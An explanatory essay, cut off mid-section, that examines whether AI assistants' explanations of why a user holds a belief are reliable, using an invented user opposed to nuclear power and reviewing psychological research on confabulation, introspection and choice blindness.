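# The reliability of AI explanations of why people hold their beliefs

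## What an explanation of someone's belief claims

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude why they distrust a politician, why they left a church, or why they oppose a new power station. The assistant usually replies with a fluent account of the person's values, upbringing and reasoning. This account is a reconstruction, which is a description given after the fact of how someone came to hold a belief or why they hold it now. Psychologists have tested people's reconstructions of their own judgments since at least the 1970s, and philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a belief rest on one reason and not another. Assistants now produce reconstructions of people's beliefs from only a few lines of text. How often these are true depends on what they claim, and even a short answer tends to make several claims.

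Ruth, an invented user, is forty-six and grew up near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, not far from the Three Mile Island plant, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. She tells an assistant this, adds that she opposes building more nuclear power stations, and asks why she does. The assistant answers:

> You care a lot about not putting burdens on people who never agreed to carry them. Growing up near Three Mile Island probably gave you a sense that reactors are dangerous and that officials play down the danger. You also find the argument convincing that nobody should build more plants before there is a permanent place to put their waste.

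The first sentence is about a value, and it explains Ruth's opinion only if she cares about imposed burdens and that concern affects her view of reactors. Her friends could confirm that she cares. The second condition means that her opposition would soften if she cared less about such burdens, or came to think that reactor towns had agreed to theirs. A supporter of nuclear power can hold the same value and apply it to the burdens of climate change.

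More has to be true for the sentence about her childhood to be correct. Ruth must have heard about the accident when she was young and been frightened by it, that fear must have developed into a view about nuclear power, and she must be more likely to oppose reactors today than she would have been without the accident. The word "probably" lowers the assistant's stated confidence but doesn't reduce how much has to be true.

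If the waste argument explains Ruth's opposition, she must accept the argument and her opposition must depend on it. She can check whether she accepts it by thinking it over. If a permanent repository opened next year and she still objected as firmly as before, that would suggest that she agrees with the argument but her opposition doesn't depend on it.

### Four things the answer might describe

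Someone who could see the whole history of Ruth's opinion would learn that Three Mile Island hardly came up at home. At twenty-three she shared a flat with a woman who was campaigning against a reactor, went to some meetings with her and came away opposed. She has forgotten most of what the speakers said. Today her opposition comes mainly from dread when she pictures a reactor and distrust of the companies that run them. Her dislike of imposed burdens adds a little, because she minds that a town can get a plant it never voted for. She also agrees with the waste argument and could defend it over dinner, but she would be just as firmly opposed without it, and it would not keep her opposed on its own.

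| Target | The question about Ruth | The answer in this history | How the assistant did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming cause | What first led her to oppose nuclear power? | The flatmate and the meetings | Wrong |
| Sustaining cause | What keeps her opposed now? | Dread, distrust, dislike of imposed burdens | Right about the burdens, wrong about waste, silent on the rest |
| Weight | How much does each consideration count? | Accident risk a great deal, waste almost nothing | Gave no amounts, and gave waste a sentence of its own |
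| Rationale | What would make her view a sensible one? | The waste argument, among others | Right |

Dread and distrust are realistic candidates for explaining why someone opposes nuclear power. UC San Diego's *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits Its Use* describes an experiment in which two groups had the same statistical information. The researchers estimated that dread led respondents to choose 40 percent less nuclear generation for 2050 than they would have chosen without it. *Values predict attitudes toward nuclear power* (Whitfield, Rosa and colleagues, 2009) found that American support was highest among people who trust the nuclear industry and its regulators.

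The forming cause is what first led the person to the belief. The sustaining cause is what keeps the person holding it now, so that they would drop or weaken it if the cause went away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares a sustaining cause to a rope that holds up a hanging plant. A belief can outlast its forming cause. Most people cannot remember how they came to believe that tigers are native to Asia, but they still believe it. Philosophers use "basing" for the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Some give a dispositional account of basing, summarised in Bondy's (2017) *Epistemic basing relation*, on which a belief rests on a reason roughly when the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason.

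That test can miss a belief's causes when each is enough to sustain it alone. Suppose, contrary to the history above, that the waste argument and the dread were each enough to keep Ruth opposed. She would still object if either one were removed, whether by opening a repository or by curing her dread, so anyone who tested them one at a time would wrongly rule out both. The philosopher Kevin McCain's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, deals with this partly through a reverse test: whether the belief would survive if the candidate reasons stayed fixed and every other direct cause were removed. So if Ruth says she would oppose nuclear power even if the waste problem were solved, she has not yet shown that waste plays no part.

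Weight is a matter of degree. An attribute weight is how much one feature of the options counts in a person's choices, such as how much waste counts when Ruth chooses an energy plan. If she chooses between pairs of plans that differ in price, accident risk and waste, her choices will show how much more of one she accepts to get less of another. An account can list every consideration correctly and still misjudge badly how much each one counts.

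A rationale is a set of reasons that would make a belief sensible, whether or not they caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but a corrupt Chancellor may do so because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. A journalist who wrote only about obesity would describe the case for the tax but miss her motive.

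Agreeing with a rationale does not make it the cause of a belief either. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes that a client is innocent of a murder because the cards say so. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that does show the client's innocence. But the crime is so grisly, and everyone is so eager to find the culprit, that the argument alone could never have convinced him; only the cards can. Philosophers disagree about whether the lawyer knows that the client is innocent, but Lehrer stipulated that the cards produce the belief. Ruth's relationship to the waste argument is roughly like the lawyer's to his proof. Language models are very good at writing such arguments, and *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) treats this as a weaker achievement than explaining a decision.

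### Confabulation, and two ways of being wrong

Confabulation is a sincere-sounding account of causes that does not draw on the real causes and is false, or true only by luck. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti 2017) gives a clinical example of a man with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months, when it was thirty years, and explained his four children by saying they were adopted. People without brain damage also confabulate. Under Coltheart and Turner's definition, which Bortolotti quotes, someone confabulates when they lack the information to answer a question, answer anyway instead of saying "I don't know", and do not mean to deceive. Coltheart and Turner expressly include questions about why a person holds a particular belief. An AI assistant's account must sound sincere to count as confabulation here, but it need not be sincere, so the term can apply whether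 or not a language model is capable of sincerity.

Bortolotti argues against making falsehood part of the definition of confabulation, since a person without the relevant evidence may still be right by accident. Suppose that Three Mile Island did frighten Ruth into her opinion. The assistant's sentence about her childhood is then true, but it is still a confabulation, because the assistant's only evidence was her home town and it would have written the same sentence if her parents had never mentioned the plant. This will happen fairly often, because plausible causes are often real ones, and an assistant could in principle be right half the time even if it confabulated every explanation.

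The same words can also be an accurate report from one person and a confabulation from another. Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who each choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia did choose it because she thought it was the brightest, so she accurately reports her reason, though she is mistaken about the stockings. Roberto chose it because of its position, so his explanation is a confabulation. Swati also chose it because of its position, but she takes the question as a request to justify her choice and gives what would normally be a decent reason for buying stockings.

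Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, thinks in effect that psychologists have treated too many people who are like Sylvia as if they were like Roberto. One of Sandis's examples is a professor who, in a bad mood, marks an essay down because it strikes him as lacking structure. The mood explains why it strikes him that way, but the lack of structure is still the consideration he acts on, and someone who asks why he marked the essay down could want to know either. Bortolotti accepts that some people who explain their choices may be like Sylvia or Swati, but finds Roberto's case the most plausible reading of the evidence.

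However that dispute is resolved, Sandis is right that the question is ambiguous, and the assistant's answer to Ruth is ambiguous in the same way. A childhood near Three Mile Island and an argument about waste could both be part of the explanation, since the childhood could be what made the argument persuasive. Ruth might have wanted to know about one or the other, but the assistant never asked which.

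This is part of why the question "how often are these accounts confabulated?" has no single answer. "Confabulated" describes where an account came from. Errors in an account's content come in two kinds, which need separate counts. False attribution is naming a cause that did not operate, and omission is failing to name one that did. The assistant named three causes of Ruth's opinion, but two of them, her childhood and the waste argument, did not operate, so its false attribution rate was two in three. Four causes did operate (the flatmate's meetings, dread, distrust and the dislike of imposed burdens), and the assistant missed three of them, so its omission rate was three in four.

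An assistant can reduce its false attributions or its omissions by letting the other increase. If it had mentioned only the imposed burdens, it would have made no false attributions but missed three of the four causes. If it had listed twenty possible influences, including the four real ones, it would have omitted nothing but made sixteen false attributions. Counting omissions also requires a list of the causes an explanation should include, because Ruth's birth and the existence of Harrisburg are causes of her opinion too, and no one would fault an assistant for leaving them out.

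People's short answers may leave out a good deal. Pew Research Center (2025) asked 983 American opponents of nuclear expansion to give their main reason in their own words. Only 2 percent mentioned a lack of confidence in how companies and regulators manage the plants, although Whitfield and colleagues found that support varied with trust. Both findings can be right, because Pew asked only for the main reason, and a person who distrusts the operator may simply say that nuclear power is unsafe. But an assistant that learned about opponents from what they say would rarely come across distrust.

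### Who is in a position to know

Ruth might seem the obvious authority because of her supposed privileged access, the philosophers' term for knowledge of one's own mind that an equally informed observer lacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers accept that people have some such advantage about their own mental states, though few now think it makes them infallible. In one of the entry's examples, Kate's therapist mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother, and Kate believes it because she trusts her therapist.

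Knowing what one believes is also easier than knowing why. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that a person who wants to know whether they expect a third world war thinks about the state of the world, not about their own mind. Ruth can find out that she opposes nuclear power in the same way, by thinking about nuclear power. If she uses this method to find out *why* she opposes it, she will find reasons to oppose nuclear power. Those reasons are a rationale for her belief. They might also be its cause, but thinking about nuclear power will not tell her whether they are.

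She may instead rely on a lay causal theory, a shared everyday assumption about what usually makes people think or choose something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives the example of someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there. That person may only be reporting why people in general enjoy parties. "People who grow up near a nuclear accident come to fear nuclear power" is the same sort of theory. It is reasonable and will be true of some of Ruth's neighbours.

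Ruth and the assistant deserve credit for correct explanations only if they do better than the observer baseline, which is how accurately an outsider with the same visible evidence explains the person's judgment. If a stranger who reads the conversation explains the judgment as well as the assistant does, the assistant has shown no special skill. Likewise, if a stranger with Ruth's evidence does as well as Ruth, her accuracy is no sign of privileged access.

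The population baseline, which is lower still, is the accuracy of an account that uses only what is typical of people. In the Pew Research Center survey, 44 percent of opponents gave a safety concern as their main reason and 14 percent gave toxic waste, while 20 percent gave no answer. An assistant that told every opponent "you are worried about safety" would match what 44 percent of them say without knowing anything about any of them. Because these are stated reasons, the figure is a baseline for guessing what people will say, and only indirectly for guessing what moved them. A fact about a person can also help predict their opinion without explaining why they hold it. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) puts support for more plants at 74 percent among men and 44 percent among women. Knowing that Ruth is a woman makes her opposition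 less surprising, but being a woman is hardly her reason for it.

Suppose, finally, that Ruth reads the assistant's paragraph and says it is exactly right. She may not know what caused her opinion, and the assistant did not observe how she formed it. She may agree with the paragraph because she shares its assumptions about people from Harrisburg.

Suppose the accident played a part for 30 percent of the opponents who grew up near the plant. If Ruth would accept the sentence about her childhood 80 percent of the time when it is true and 40 percent of the time when it is false, her "yes" raises the probability that it is true from 30 percent to about 46 percent. If she would accept it 80 percent of the time in either case, because it is what anyone would expect, her "yes" leaves the probability at 30 percent.

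## How well people can report the causes of their judgments

Ruth's "yes" would be better evidence if people could generally tell what had caused their opinions. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson argued that they mostly cannot, and psychologists have built on or attacked their article ever since. Others had already suggested that people are aware of the results of their thinking but not of the thinking itself. For example, people asked for their mother's maiden name recall it at once, but if asked how they found it, they will probably say that it just came to them.

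People who have no idea how they retrieved a name will readily explain why they took a job or dislike a colleague. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that these explanations come from lay causal theories rather than from observing the causes. On their account, people report something as the cause of a judgment if it seems like the sort of thing that would lead to it, and they are right when the theory happens to fit the case. This is the boldest part of the argument, because it means that even a long run of correct answers would not show that people can observe the causes of their judgments.

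An experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931 suggests that people can be wrong about what led them to a solution. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and usually within 45 seconds they had tied a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Slightly under a third later said that the swinging cord had helped, but even their correct answers may not have come from introspection. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

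### Causes that experimenters planted

Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments used planted causes, which are influences that experimenters assign at random to measure their effect. In one, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and later responded to prompts such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were expected to say "Tide" more often. Eight such pairs doubled the frequency of the target words, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but hardly any gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mother used it, or they liked the box.

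In the stocking experiment, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, cites a follow-up article reporting that 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent chose each pair, from left to right. No one mentioned position. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it, usually "with a worried glance at the interviewer".

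Besides omitting real causes, people also named false ones. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The scene affected both groups equally, yet 86 percent of those who had read the passage said it increased the impact. Similarly, the noise of a power saw outside the room had no detectable effect on how students rated a film, but 55 percent of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

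People can also mistake an effect for a cause. In one study, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They said these features had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they saw the features. Something similar could happen to Ruth. If she dreads reactors, the argument about waste may seem stronger to her than it otherwise would, and she may then give it as her reason for opposing reactors.

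These experiments don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. (They add that their own guesses about which influences would matter were no better than the participants' reports.) The experiments also don't identify which individuals were mistaken. If 10 percent of students say "Tide" without a prompt and 20 percent say it with one, then about half of the prompted students who said it would have done so anyway, and "my mother uses Tide" may be a good explanation for them. Similarly, a quarter of shoppers would have picked the rightmost pair of stockings if position had no effect. On the simplest reading, then, position changed the choice of about 15 of every 40 shoppers who picked that pair, and one who denied its influence could well have been right.

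### Strangers who gave the same answers

The claim that people explain their judgments by consulting shared theories needs evidence beyond showing that they miss a cause. That evidence comes mainly from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, which Nisbett and Wilson describe in detail.

Women read a long application file for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied five factors: whether the file mentioned that the applicant was attractive, whether it mentioned superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated how much she liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, and then rated how much each factor had influenced each judgment.

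A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was quite attractive would affect their liking for that person. The experimenters knew the true average effect of each factor, so they could compare it with both the observers' answers and the reports of the people who had read the files.

| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects |
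|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers knew what had affected their judgments of intelligence, and the observers' guesses were also accurate, correlating 0.98 with the true effects. Most people know that good grades make a person seem clever. For the other judgments, the readers' reports and the observers' guesses were about equally useless.

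Nisbett and Wilson concluded that psychologists should credit people with awareness only when their reports are more accurate than those of observers. By that standard, even the readers' 0.94 for intelligence is not evidence of awareness, because the observers did just as well.

Agreement between the two groups does not always mean they used the same method, though. On the intelligence judgments, readers might have observed their own thinking while observers relied on theory, and they would still have agreed because both were nearly right. The liking judgments are better evidence of a shared theory, because readers and observers agreed closely with each other but not at all with the facts, and it is hard to see how else they could have made the same mistakes. Bibb Latané and John Darley had found the same pattern in their experiments on emergencies. People were less likely to help when others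 were present but insisted that the others had made no difference, and people who only heard a description of the experiments also expected no difference.

Each correlation in the table's last column covers only five factors, too few to show that people had no self-knowledge, even about these judgments. With five points, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91.

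### What the critics found

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that no result could disprove the theory, because it treated wrong reports as evidence that participants lacked access to the causes of their judgments and explained correct reports by saying that participants' own theories happened to be right. They also thought that Nisbett and Bellows had used the wrong statistics, because averages can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like the applicant less, and each reader reported this correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be about zero, so the analysis would not show that every reader was right.

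Smith and Miller reanalysed the data reader by reader and found what they considered clear evidence of access. MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983) reports small positive correlations between calling an item influential and giving an above-average rating. These could reflect self-knowledge, but a reader who remembers giving a high rating might also infer that the applicant's good points must have influenced her, and an observer who saw the rating could infer the same.

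Another complaint was that each participant saw only one version of the materials, and so could not be expected to notice an effect that even the experimenters could detect only by comparing groups. Nisbett, writing later with Lee Ross, replied that "life itself has a between design". I think this is the right reply in Ruth's case, since she has grown up only once and cannot compare herself with a version of herself who grew up in Kansas. But it makes her mistakes look less like a defect of introspection, because anyone would need that comparison.

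In a 1980 experiment recounted by MacCoun, Peter White had each participant rate 32 fictional people, so that they could see how their liking changed with the traits. Some participants explained each judgment immediately, and others did so a week later, when White assumed they would have forgotten the process and have only their theories left. The immediate reports were more accurate for three of the traits. But *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed White's data and found no sign that memory of the process had helped. It also reported a redesigned experiment with 51 students, which did not support White either. In an experiment with 146 participants, MacCoun had some think aloud and told others to attend closely to how they were judging. Participants' reports were more accurate than chance, but neither instruction made a significant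 difference.

Other results from the period were mixed. In a study by Wright and Rip, 140 high-school students and their parents ranked imaginary colleges, and people reported what had mattered to them more accurately than their relatives could. Kraut and Lewis warned participants that they would be asked about their judgments, and found a correlation of 0.42 between reported and actual influence. The correlation fell to 0.15 once they allowed for what uninvolved observers would have expected. Weiss and Brown's study was the closest to everyday life. Women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences. Although diaries cannot prove what caused a mood, the women's final estimates of what had affected theirs differed widely from the weights that the researchers calculated from the diaries. Strangers' estimates were almost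 identical to the women's.

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that people can report what they were attending to, because it passes through short-term memory, and that they can do so best while they are still attending to it. Someone who says aloud the numbers they are adding up only has to voice what is already in mind. Someone who describes an image must first find words for it. Someone who explains their motives may have to infer things they never attended to, and those inferences may be wrong.

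Ericsson and Simon accepted most of Nisbett and Wilson's results but attributed them to the questions participants were asked. In one older experiment, people who had taken a placebo pill tolerated much stronger electric shocks, and the experimenter asked them why they supposed they had taken more shock than average. Ericsson and Simon doubted that participants would realise they should consult their memory of the experience. They also suggested checking how specific a report is. Someone who merely agrees that they used subgoals to solve a problem may be guessing, but if they describe a particular subgoal that fits the other evidence, it is harder to explain how they could do so without remembering it.

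Ruth's question meets almost none of their conditions. She is asking about years of thinking, she did not report on it at the time, and asking why encourages her to infer. Their defence of verbal reports therefore does little to support her account of her opinion, though it would support a description of her thoughts given while she reads a news story about a reactor.

### What the stockings prove

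Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, question the belief that unconscious influences often drive people's decisions. They argue that tests of awareness should be reliable, sensitive, immediate and relevant to what produced the decision. The stocking experiment may not meet the relevance requirement. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that shoppers might have worked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later pairs. If so, a shopper compared each pair with the one before and ended up preferring the last. She could truthfully say that she was judging quality and paid no attention to position, even though the order affected her choice.

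Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that poor measures of awareness weaken the case for unconscious influence, but think that Newell and Shanks understate the remaining evidence. Newell and Shanks have since extended their argument in a book, *Open Minded* (2023), where they contend that much of the evidence fails to replicate. Dewey reviews the book in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*.

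Studies of the position effect itself have had mixed results. In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006) found the effect in only one spatial arrangement, and people could predict it if they had enough detail to imagine the situation. Other researchers have found that shoppers prefer the middle. In an experiment that Nakajima and colleagues describe, participants wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, which led them to pick goods from a shelf with the other hand. Those using the right hand took 62 percent of their items from the rightmost row, and those using the left took 63 percent from the leftmost. The effect of position in that setting depended largely on which hand was free. The original shoppers only had to name a pair, so this may not explain their choices, but it suggests that the experimenters' own description of the cause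 could be incomplete.

The philosophy paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and confuse introspection with reasoning or looking back. On this reading, a shopper's failure to notice the effect of position is not evidence that she cannot introspect on her deciding. This may well defend introspection against the stocking experiment, but it does not help someone who wants to know what caused an opinion, because it treats causes as something introspection cannot reveal.

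Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that nobody was continuing the original research programme. They took it up themselves with experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their recorded choice for another. A direct test of whether people know how much each consideration influenced their judgments came later.

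### When people do know what mattered to them

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had American adults make 100 choices, each between two options that differed on nine attributes. In two studies the options were homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers told all participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to explain it afterwards.

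The researchers then inferred the attribute weights from the choices. In the standard model, a person scores each option on every attribute, multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

value of an option = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight 9 × score 9)

A person choosing between two homes might give size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20 and everything else zero. If Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and Home B scores 0.3 and 0.9, then A is worth 0.415 and B 0.405, so the person narrowly prefers A. Someone who weighted size and kitchen quality equally would clearly prefer B. One such choice reveals little about a person's weights, but 100 choices narrow them down considerably.

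Not everyone calculates like this. Some people decide based on a single attribute, some give equal weight to every attribute they care about, and some notice which option is better on an attribute but not by how much. These shortcuts and their combinations, along with the full calculation, make six possible methods. Only 40 percent of participants used the full calculation. Earlier studies assumed that everyone did, so they may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

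After choosing, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether each shortcut described what they had done.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who reported their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

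These correlations are high, and they do not depend on the people who cared about only one thing and had only to name it. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. They were much better at predicting how many people would report their whole method correctly, which was 36 percent. That is about twice the rate expected from guessing, but most people still got some part of their method wrong.

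To find the observer baseline, the researchers showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they described that participant's weights and method. The observers' correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants' own. Observers were also less likely to identify the whole method correctly. Participants therefore knew something about their choices that observers could not work out from the same evidence. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts otherwise, so this result also answers the complaint that no evidence could count against the theory.

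It is less clear whether participants observed their own thinking or drew on facts about themselves, such as a long-standing hatred of small rooms. Morris and colleagues consider the second explanation less likely because experience choosing homes or films was not associated with greater accuracy, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were describing. They do not claim to have ruled it out. The distinction matters less for judging an assistant's answer than it does in psychology, because the assistant starts without either kind of knowledge.

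People's accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and how much insight they reported on questionnaires did not predict it. So Ruth's confidence that she knows herself well would be a poor guide to whether she does.

The findings are compatible with much of the older evidence, because the two sets of experiments tested different things. Morris and colleagues put nine plausible considerations in a table and, shortly after people made their choices, asked how much each had counted. They did not ask people to detect an influence that was missing from the table, such as an option's place on the screen. Ruth might do quite well at reporting how she trades off price, accident risk and waste when she compares energy plans, but that would not show that she could identify a flatmate's influence two decades earlier. Morris and colleagues warn that influences may be harder to report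 when nobody lists them, and that people may be unwilling to see or admit social biases.

### What an assistant has to go on

A language model learns from text in which people explain themselves and each other, so it picks up many common theories about what causes people's judgments. When Ruth gives it three facts and asks why she opposes nuclear power, its position is much like that of the observers in the Nisbett and Bellows experiment, who judged from a brief description. Those observers did very well when the common theory was correct, but when it was wrong they made the same mistakes as the people whose judgments they were explaining. Ruth and the assistant could share a mistake in the same way.

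Ruth has private evidence that the assistant lacks. Even Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know what they were attending to, what they intended and many facts about their past, and that some people know they react to certain things in unusual ways. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because of the guests can at least check that their worst enemies weren't there. Similarly, Ruth can notice whether she feels dread when she pictures a reactor. The assistant can use that evidence only if she mentions it, and it can't tell whether she feels dread from the remark "I grew up near Harrisburg".

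Evidence about Ruth's choices could partly make up for this. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, the fitted weights came from a statistical model that had no access to anyone's thoughts but had data on 100 carefully designed choices. An assistant with similar data about Ruth could estimate how much weight she gives to accident risk, perhaps better than she could. In an ordinary conversation, however, it has only a few sentences, far less than the paid observers had, and no data on her choices.

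Ruth's advantage probably shrinks with time. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that the longer people wait before explaining a judgment, the more stereotyped their explanations become, because they forget the real influences and fill the gaps with plausible ones. Ruth formed her opinion twenty-three years ago. If she has forgotten the meetings that changed her mind, she may, like the assistant, explain it by her childhood near Three Mile Island because that seems a plausible cause.

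## Choice blindness and the defence of choices people did not make

The stocking experiment suggested that many shoppers were wrong about what had influenced them, but it couldn't show which ones. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University in Sweden found a way to identify individual cases. They let a person choose, secretly swapped the chosen option for the rejected one, and asked for the person's reasons. If the person then praises a feature that only the rejected option has, that feature cannot be why they chose as they did.

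### Swapped faces

The best-known choice blindness experiment uses a card trick. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter held up two photographs, the participant pointed at one, and the experimenter laid both face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For six of the pairs, he then asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of those six, he had hidden a photograph of the other face behind the one the participant chose, and he slid the hidden photograph across instead while his sleeve covered the chosen one.

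Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps when they happened. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to look instead of two or five seconds, but still no more than 27 percent, even when the faces looked quite different.

The researchers then interviewed everyone, starting with vague questions about the experiment. Before revealing the trick, they asked the unsuspecting participants whether they would notice such a swap. Of those who had missed every one, 84 percent said they would. After the reveal, anyone who said they had noticed could pick out the swapped photographs. Even with credit given to people who also picked out unswapped photographs, participants detected no more than 26 percent of the swaps in total.

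Some of the reasons participants gave could only be about the face they had been given in place of their choice. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons could only be about the face they had chosen, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Many reasons would have suited either face.

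If people invent reasons for the swapped faces but report real ones for the others, the two sets of answers might sound different. In 2006 Johansson and colleagues looked for differences in 391 answers from a new experiment with 80 people. They counted hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter, concrete details, emotional words and signs that other researchers had linked to lying. They also compared the meanings of the answers statistically.

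The researchers had expected huge differences between how people explained their real choices and how they explained choices they had not made, but found almost none. When the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, they used slightly more nouns about faces they had really chosen (8.9 percent of words against 7.8) and slightly more positive adjectives (4.7 against 3.7). Neither difference appeared in the 2005 answers, and neither is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The methods were sensitive enough to find more than twenty differences between men's and women's answers.

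The 2005 article raises the possibility that people usually confabulate their reasons, even when nobody has swapped their choice. The similarity of the answers doesn't establish that, because a true report and an invented one can sound alike. But it does mean a listener can't easily tell them apart by how detailed, confident or heartfelt they sound. An AI assistant reading a user's explanation of their own opinion has the same difficulty.

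### Swapped opinions

Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, recalls that two commentators objected in 2006 that people may not care much which of two strangers is prettier, and suggested trying moral issues instead. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg did so in 2012, using a questionnaire on a clipboard. People rated how far they agreed with a page of moral statements, turned to a second page, and then turned back to discuss their answers. Meanwhile, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements with the opposite meaning underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that buying sex is morally reprehensible where prostitution is legal now appeared to strongly agree that it is defensible. The experimenter summed up the false position aloud and asked the person to explain it.

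According to Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, participants spotted about a third of the reversals at once when the statements were general moral principles, and later said they had noticed another 8 percent. They spotted nearly half when the statements concerned current issues. Overall, 69 percent of participants accepted at least one of their two reversed statements.

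In 2013 Hall and colleagues reported a similar experiment from the last month of a Swedish election campaign. The researchers asked 162 people which of two coalitions they would vote for and how they felt about 12 issues that divided the coalitions. While each person filled in the form, the experimenter prepared a strip of false ratings and later pasted it over the real ones. Participants corrected only 22 percent of the false ratings. The experimenter then added up the answers, which now favoured the coalition the person opposed, and 92 percent of participants accepted the result as their own. When the researchers asked again how they would vote, 45 percent had moved in the direction of the false result. They included people who switched coalitions (10 percent) and people who went from clear support to undecided (19 percent).

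The explanations can be persuasive. In a later study, a woman rated her agreement with restoring a tax on the rich at 93 out of 100, and the survey then showed her answer as 15. She explained the lower score by saying that "just because you earn more money you shouldn't get punished for that". A man who had supported free downloading of copyrighted material for personal use defended the opposite view. He said this might seem strange because he downloaded things all the time, and then talked about the income that entertainers lose.

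A falsified answer does not always affect related opinions. Before the 2016 American election, Strandberg and others made people's ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump look more moderate than they were. Participants corrected 12 percent of the changes in a paper survey and 41 percent online, and most then explained why they were open-minded. Even so, their overall ratings of the two candidates afterwards did not differ from a control group's.

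The most consistent predictor of whether people notice a reversal is how extreme their original opinion was. Even so, in the 2012 study, people missed 31 percent of the reversals when they had marked the very end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general noticed no more than others did. Politically active people noticed more reversals on current issues in the 2012 study, but political involvement made no difference in experiments Strandberg and others published in 2018. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2019), Strandberg, Hall and colleagues measured several traits in 118 people, including how central each issue was to them, how committed they were to their view and how much they valued consistency. Only extremity predicted whether people corrected the false answers.

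### Arguing for the wrong answer

In most of these studies, the researchers revealed the trick soon afterwards, so they couldn't see whether its effect lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues waited a week before revealing it in their 2018 study, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*.

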